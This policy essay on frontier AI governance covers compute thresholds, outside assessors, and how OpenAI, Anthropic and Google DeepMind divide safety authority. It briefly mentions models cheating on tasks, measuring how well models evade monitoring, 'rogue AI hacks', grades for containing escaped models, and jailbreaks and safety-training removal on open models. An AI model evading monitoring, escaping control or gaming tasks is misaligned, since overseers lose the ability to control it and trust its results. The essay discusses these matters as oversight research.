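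An inspector would therefore need records from the company or its cloud supplier. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its embedded evaluators will monitor such figures.

An agreement among the leading developers would leave out much of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. A newcomer with enough money could rent some of the rest, so an agreement might also need to include the cloud companies.

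### An advantage worth protecting

Fixed testing requirements burden small companies most, in compute as well as money. Reserving 10,000 chips for safety tests takes up 1% of capacity at a company with a million chips, but 50% at a company with 20,000. A leading developer may therefore welcome a rule that requires large-scale testing. Monitoring that uses 20% as much compute as the work it covers is fairer because it takes a similar share from every company.

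Developers can also protect a lead by controlling access to their models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was troubled mainly by Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. The policy could also have misled assessors, who might have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the model's best.

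### What it costs to check a claim

Outsiders can test a released model fairly cheaply. In 2025 a team led by Princeton researchers spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine sets of tasks for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an amount a university could afford. But even well-funded public bodies have small budgets compared with the companies they examine. The UK's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, and Anthropic now spends more than that on compute and infrastructure in a day.

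Claims about training are much more expensive to check. If a developer says a new training method stops its models from cheating on tasks, anyone testing this independently would have to train one model with the method and another without it, both large enough for the cheating to appear. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Outsiders usually have to either use a smaller model, which lets the developer object that the results don't apply to its own, or ask the developer for its data.

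A developer may share its data with outside assessors but still keep it from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. To its credit, Anthropic let METR disclose this. Still, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. In a close race, developers often most want to hide from rivals the evidence that would best inform the public about their progress.

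### Suppliers as enforcers

A cloud company could refuse to rent out its largest clusters until the customer had let an outside assessor examine its safety work. Visa, Mastercard and other payment card companies already do something similar by requiring shops that take cards to meet a common security standard, and the largest shops must pass a yearly assessment. Few shops can afford to turn cards away, so the requirement works largely without legal backing.

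Frontier developers have more choice of supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several, so a supplier that imposed strict conditions would risk losing business to a more lenient one. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a new condition might have to wait for renewal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that Anthropic was planning to buy many TPUs in 2026, which would reduce its dependence on rented compute. Nvidia could put pressure on OpenAI, but not much on Google. If the suppliers agreed to refuse a customer together, they would risk an antitrust suit.

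Suppliers have also invested in the companies they would be policing. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft together promised it up to $15 billion. A supplier that delayed one of these customers would lose rental income and damage its investment. Google also competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic could reasonably suspect that a safety condition from Google was meant to help Gemini.

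A law could impose the same condition on every supplier. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed the next year, and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

Without such a law, suppliers would probably be more useful for providing evidence than for enforcement. A cloud company's records could help confirm that a customer had stopped a large training run, and sharing them with an auditor would cost the company far less than turning the customer away.

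### What a compute threshold still covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would take about a month to perform that many. Compute is a convenient criterion because developers can calculate it before training starts, while they can test a model's abilities only afterwards.

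In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, including some that set performance records. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that he credited rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more ability out of the same compute. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

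Rules that apply only above 10^26 may therefore not cover several of the most capable models on sale. They probably still cover Anthropic itself, because under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

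A fixed compute threshold also covers less over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, so its threshold should stay useful for longer, but it also covers more harmless models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) now recommends baseline standards for all AI companies.

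Thresholds based on harm can also miss important events. California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The user backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements. Plan A, one such proposal, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute, more clusters are big enough and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be more than 10^26. In that case, monitoring would still give governments some time, though less than Plan A aims for.

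Compute remains important even if the final training run is modest. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, and Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A threshold based on a company's total compute or research spending would therefore be harder to avoid than one based on a single model, since a company that spends $10 billion in a quarter is clearly large.

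In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The company would not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in response but listed drawbacks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning had improved them. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety risks.

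Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new models. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would take part. Regulators can calculate training compute by multiplying chips by hours, but these other measurements require experts with access. Regulators therefore need outside assessors more as training compute reveals less about a model.

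### Are fewer hands safer?

One argument for keeping frontier AI in a few companies is that it limits misuse. Powerful models can help people break into computer systems or build biological weapons, so the fewer people who control such models, the fewer can abuse them. Asawa, Gonzalez and Konwinski agree that this danger is real but think concentration is also dangerous.

Supporters of concentration also assume that governments can supervise a few companies more easily than many. Data centres are easier to count when fewer companies own them, but supervisors also have to understand what they inspect, and most people with that understanding work for the developers. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that even nuclear weapons programmes left enough independent scientists who understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy.

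The argument for concentration also depends on the few companies being careful. Konwinski thinks many of their leaders are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people who are able to look for them. His examples from aviation and medicine support letting many people examine AI systems more than they support letting many people have them, since engineers worldwide learn from plane crashes but only trained pilots may fly airliners.

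Concentration would also have to last to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models using a small share of the world's compute, and Kaplan's figures suggest that latecomers will need fewer chips than the leaders did. Limiting access may therefore only delay their spread. A delay is valuable if defenders use it, as some did in Project Glasswing, but it is a poor reason to give a few companies lasting control.

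The hardest disagreement is over whether misuse or concentrated control is the worse harm, and nobody has reliable estimates of either risk. Asawa and Gonzalez worry that a few companies would become single points of failure for everyone who builds on their models, and that a few unelected people would decide who may use them. Someone who expects a single act of misuse to kill millions may accept this concentration, but someone who thinks that people seldom recover power once they lose it will not.

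Both sides have interests at stake. Developers profit from exclusivity, and their critics propose new research institutions that would employ people like themselves. Asawa and Gonzalez also thank Konwinski for comments on a draft, so the two essays aren't independent.

But much of the dispute goes away if one group can hold a model and another can judge whether it is safe. The danger of misuse is a reason to limit who has the weights, but not to let the owner alone decide whether the model is safe. The danger of concentrated power is a strong reason to give outsiders a say in that decision. If a developer keeps its weights private because the model is dangerous, it has already acknowledged a risk that outsiders could check.

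### Open weights

Open weights give outside researchers more freedom than any other form of access. Researchers can study the model's internals, retrain it, repeat an experiment years later on the same version and publish without anyone's approval. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, tested them on its own computers and published a report that DeepSeek had no opportunity to redact. Under a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

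The same freedom lets anyone remove the safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can't recall the released copies, repair them or see who is using them.

Some protection can survive a model's release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. But they could still use the information if a user supplied it, so the method works best against people who don't already have it.

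The danger a release adds depends on which models are already available. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the best open models were still some months behind in late 2026. Publishing a model no better than those anyone can already download adds little danger and gives researchers another model to study, but publishing the world's best hacking model would be reckless. It is therefore sensible to ask frontier developers to release older models once open rivals match them.

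Open models can't replace access to the leading closed ones, because a weakness in Llama may not exist in Claude. Asawa and Gonzalez also doubt that private companies will pay for enough open models at the frontier, since the return is uncertain.

### Compute and access for outsiders

Governments have built some public research compute. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the AI Security Institute has priority access to it. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource has supplied compute to several hundred research projects since 2024. These machines are useful for studying open models and developing tests, but OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI offers. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for California, and the consortium has until 1 January 2027 to report.

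Konwinski wants something much larger, a "research commons" with frontier-scale compute and money from governments, companies and philanthropists. He concedes its budget would not match those of the largest developers. So far it consists mainly of a resolution he and others made at a meeting in the summer of 2026.

Developers could also reserve some of their own compute for assessors. One percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would be about 12,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of Isambard-AI. Companies give assessors credits for running models, but no frontier developer appears to have promised outsiders a fixed share of its compute. Even a promise might not be enough. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to its own team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The team dissolved within a year, and Fortune reported that it had never received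 that much. Outsiders would be wise to ask for a contract that states the amount and lets someone other than the developer decide which projects receive it.

Training a model across scattered computers would reduce researchers' dependence on the large cloud companies. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The training used roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the SB 53 threshold. If the technique ever worked for frontier models, it would also help people who wanted to avoid inspection, because no single site would be large enough to attract attention.

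Secure access to closed models has delivered more, including METR's assessments of four companies' internal models. Closed developers could extend this access by offering something like the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project that runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers inspect and alter the models' internal activity remotely. They could do this without handing over their weights or building a new data centre. Asawa and Gonzalez object that developers still choose the researchers, decide what they may study and can end their access at any time. An independent panel could take over those decisions, with developers allowed to refuse a researcher only for a security reason given in writing.

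## Who inside the company can commit it

A developer's safety staff may be convinced that outsiders should check their work but be unable to commit the company to it. For example, an independent panel could decide which researchers get access to a closed model only if someone at the developer had the authority to give the panel that power, and someone else may be able to take it back.

The three leading developers divide this authority differently. The table gives the position near the end of 2026.

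| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a risky release | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's executives and internal review councils |
| Can overrule them | Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Board of directors | Alphabet's management and board |
| Chooses the directors | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats) and founders (three) | Alphabet's shareholders, with two founders holding about half the votes |
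| Can sue to enforce the mission | Mainly two state attorneys general | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares | No one, because Alphabet has no such legal duty |

### What a public benefit corporation may do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

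The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest, so the form permits costly safety measures without requiring any. Suppose the directors must decide whether to delay a model for two months so that outsiders can examine it, at a cost of $2 billion. They may approve the delay to protect the public or refuse it because shareholders would lose too much. Either decision is lawful if the directors are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and reach a decision that someone of sound judgement could have made.

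Directors of ordinary corporations have a lot of freedom too, since courts rarely question a decision that could plausibly help long-term profits. But they have less freedom than directors of a public benefit corporation to openly put another goal first. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, a minority owner, to protect the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company couldn't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Directors selling control of an ordinary company must also usually seek the best price, whereas those of a public benefit corporation could reject the highest bidder because it planned to scrap the company's safeguards.

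Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit far easier to bring. Before it, shareholders needed the full 2%, which was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation investors gave the company in May. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,000 shares are now enough, and several critics could pool theirs. They would still have to show that no sensible director could have made the decision. Other shareholders could also sue the board for spending too much on safety.

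凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic's legal status protects directors from angry investors when they make AI safety decisions that don't serve shareholders alone. That is broadly right, but the same law also protects directors who do very little. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but by default they don't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

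### OpenAI's board crisis and what followed

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. From 2019 its non-profit board controlled a commercial company that could raise money from investors. On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

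Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. The crisis therefore didn't directly test whether the board could enforce a safety commitment, but it did show that a legal right gives a board little power when staff and investors can both leave.

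In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the non-profit in control, and completed a different restructuring in October after accepting 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still called the result contrary to the charity's mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

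OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's deal with the state.

One condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. In the example of the two-month delay, OpenAI's directors couldn't count the $2 billion as a loss to investors. They might still argue that the company needs the money to carry out its mission, so a determined board could get around the rule. Not For Private Gain (2026) nevertheless considers it the most important of the 20 concessions.

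The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release even when the company's own danger thresholds would allow it. KPBS (2025) quoted Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett as saying the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. This power is easier to use than the board's power to remove the chief executive, which it tried in 2023, because staff are less likely to resign over a month's delay to a model than over the loss of a popular chief executive.

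The committee would, however, be acting against colleagues, since many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, didn't serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the chair, is one of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became another in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

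The critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year later, there still seems to be no public case of the committee halting a release against management's wishes. The committee may be timid, or management may take its likely objections into account beforehand. Outsiders can't tell which because the company publishes little about how the committee works.

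The conditions may not be permanent either. A scholar who compared the two companies' structures told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI had trouble listing its shares at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. But OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

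Anthropic splits control among five classes of shares, as described in its prospectus and in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
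| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave them with a majority of the general votes. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of Class A. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

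The Trust is meant to represent the mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Four of its five seats were filled in October, by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

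To stop a release that the chief executive had approved, the Trust would have to work through other people. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise against the release, ask for an external review, or urge the directors to overrule the chief executive. If the directors they had chosen refused, the trustees could replace them. Each of these steps takes longer than a release, which takes minutes. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but its most obvious way to do so is through these slow steps, whereas OpenAI's committee can act directly.

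The Trust can also lose its majority on the board through a vacancy. One of its four seats fell vacant in May and was still empty in October, although the Trust could have filled it. That left the board evenly split between three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, that the chief executive could normally break a tie under the charter then in force.

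Even with all the seats filled, the Trust may not have the final say on one of its four directors. If it appoints this "designated" director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, 凤凰网 reports. The founders elect three directors, so together with the employees they could in effect decide four of the seven seats. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees can overrule the Trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules usually require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Trust's control has therefore helped a founder join the committee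 that can challenge its decisions about the designated director.

Employees may turn out to be a good safeguard, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. They also own shares. According to the prospectus, outside investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warned them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in Mowshowitz's reading, the company played down both the risk and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did.

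### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

DeepMind once tried to get the kind of independence that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are supposed to provide. After Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They looked at forms used by non-profits, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and made the combined group central to its product plans.

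DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and it depended on Google for money and chips. OpenAI's non-profit had legal control before the investors arrived, and Anthropic created its Trust while investors were competing for a stake. A developer that wants to bind itself has far more power to do so before it sells control than afterwards.

Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety decisions. Its February 2025 safety framework named several, including an AGI Safety Council, but Google can reorganise them at any time. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with no public purpose in its charter. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Demis Hassabis can propose a standards body and help plan one, but a commitment that seriously limited Google's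 products would need approval from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and couldn't last if Page and Brin opposed it.

This arrangement helps anyone trying to persuade Google, because it is clear whose agreement matters. Page and Brin could also make Alphabet accept a costly commitment that every other shareholder disliked. But if Page and Brin changed their minds, no one would have a special duty to object.

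### What staff can change

OpenAI's employees got the board to reverse its firing of the chief executive, but Google's staff have come closer to enforcing an ethical limit. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce, and they won partly because the contract was worth very little to Google. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, when far more military money was on offer.

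Resignations have a more mixed record. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved his team anyway. The same month, Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped that clause within days. The clause was indefensible and easy to drop, while giving Leike's team what it wanted would have taken compute away from products.

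Jacob Coxon and Bilal Chughtai resigned in September 2026. Their resignations drew attention to an existing debate but are hard to link to any company's decision, because OpenAI had paused training in August and the three leading developers were already discussing a standards body. Someone who resigns also gives up a vote inside the company, and often the access needed to learn whether anything has changed.

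In theory, employees can blow the whistle without leaving their jobs. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices that a training run has no monitoring may have to rely on general whistleblower law. That law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and leaving a training run unmonitored may be legal even if it is dangerous.

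Protecting staff who report a problem also does little good if the people who receive the report already know about it, as reportedly happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. If staff could take such concerns straight to the Foundation's safety committee, the concerns would reach people who can halt the model. Anthropic could let staff go to its Trust in a similar way, though the trustees would then have to persuade the board.

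Staff have influence mainly because developers compete for them and can't easily replace them. That influence may shrink as AI does more of the research, so employees who want binding commitments would do better to ask for them soon.

### What investors ask for

Investors have mostly pushed developers to loosen outside control. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it reserved the right to cut the total to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. The attorneys general shaped the terms, but investors had made it very expensive to keep the old structure. The Straits Times linked Anthropic's short wait before using new models in its research to investors' pressure for releases.

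Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept less control than companies tend to assume. Buyers knew that the founders would outvote them and that the Trust would choose most of the board. Anthropic still expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If OpenAI asks for looser conditions before its own listing, the attorneys general can cite that figure.

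Investors without votes can still apply pressure through the share price. At $83 a share, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away most of this wealth, which weakens their incentive to avoid a delay, but not all of the company's thousands of employees have made the same pledge. Suppliers are also invested. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and Broadcom about $1 billion.

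Some shareholders might prefer more caution. A pension fund owns a piece of nearly every large company, so an AI accident that damaged banks and hospitals could cost it more than a delay at Anthropic would. But if Anthropic's founders opposed a safety proposal, it would fail even if every outside shareholder voted for it, because those shareholders hold less than half the votes. Much the same is true at Alphabet. Investors who want safer conduct would have to persuade the founders or refuse to buy shares.

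Critics tried to influence investors just before the listing. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

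In its prospectus, filed three weeks earlier, Anthropic had in effect answered the main charge. Mowshowitz found that the company presented self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and said that without it, the company would lose to its rivals. The explanation is candid, but it would hardly satisfy people who object to the race itself.

The statement didn't stop the sale, which closed two days later with the underwriters taking every extra share available to them. The shares ended that day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price. Anthropic later delayed its next training run, which was closer to what the signatories wanted, but Amodei presented the delay as a precaution and said he already favoured slowing down. So far the statement seems to have drawn attention without changing a decision. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring got further because it targeted two officials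 who could sue the company.

### Companies run by one person

Some industry observers think developers controlled by one person do worse on safety than those where control is more widely spread. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI and Liang Wenfeng controls the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave each of these three developers a D or D− for safety, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C or C+.

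This might happen because a person who answers to no one can be unusually careful or unusually reckless, while a group tends to avoid extremes. If a careful owner delays a model, rivals carry on, but a reckless owner can release something that harms everyone. A reckless owner therefore does more damage than a careful one prevents. Someone who expects the industry's normal course to end in disaster might still think an unusual owner is worth the risk, but that looks like a poor gamble if any one company can cause a catastrophe and none can prevent one alone.

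The evidence is very thin. If the grades were unrelated to control, the three companies that are each controlled by one person would still finish in the bottom three places about one time in 20. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because people noticed the pattern after seeing how the companies behaved and could have sorted them in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were also all founded by people who talked about the dangers of AI from the start, which could explain their better grades even if their boards made no difference. The institute's grades also partly reward governance, so the comparison is somewhat circular. In Guidelight's grades for containing escaped models, Anthropic tied with Meta for last place.

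It isn't clear which group Google DeepMind belongs to, because two people control its parent company. Altman doesn't have a controlling stake in OpenAI, but he defeated a board that had the legal right to remove him.

Concentrated control lets a developer commit faster, but it also makes it easier for the developer to back out. Zuckerberg drafted the Joint Commitment and signed it for Meta within about a week. Stan reports that its signatories aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director on Meta's committee who objects too strongly. Altman would find it harder to remove Kolter, because the Foundation chooses its own directors and two attorneys general are entitled to ask why Kolter left.

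## Laws, licences and government pressure

A founder or a board can usually cancel a company's safety promise, so many people who want outsiders involved prefer a law. A legal duty penalises refusal, and it also removes the competitive disadvantage of going first, because rivals have the same duty.

In the two-company example, each company gets 50 with no law and 64 if a law makes both accept outside checks. If the law binds only one, that company gets 38 and its rival gets 76. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to insist that a rule cover everyone. Senator Adam Schiff of California drew the same conclusion about independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wanted legislation to require them at all companies.

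The penalty must also be large enough to make up for undetected refusals. Refusing was worth 12 in the example, so a regulator that catches one refusal in ten needs a penalty above 120.

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have the best-known laws on frontier models. The table shows what each law requires a developer to hand to others.

| | European Union | California | New York |
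|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York |
| What they hand over | A safety framework and a risk report on each model, to the regulator | A public framework, a public report on each model, and quarterly summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Much the same, plus details of who owns the company |
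| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside testing | Usually | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

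The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that sign it agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it meets the Act's requirements another way.

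The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives an outside body real authority, although developers don't need its approval before a release. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, and no fines seem to have been reported by early December.

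California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on public disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), lawmakers risked locking in bad rules if they acted too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they waited. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

The law also lets California's attorney general sue a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to promise less. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any particular test. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models,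 but the description could be short.

California's $1 million fine is too small to enforce an expensive duty. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $1.5 billion. The California fine may be enough to enforce a duty to publish documents, since publishing costs little and no company wants to be the first one sued under an AI safety law.

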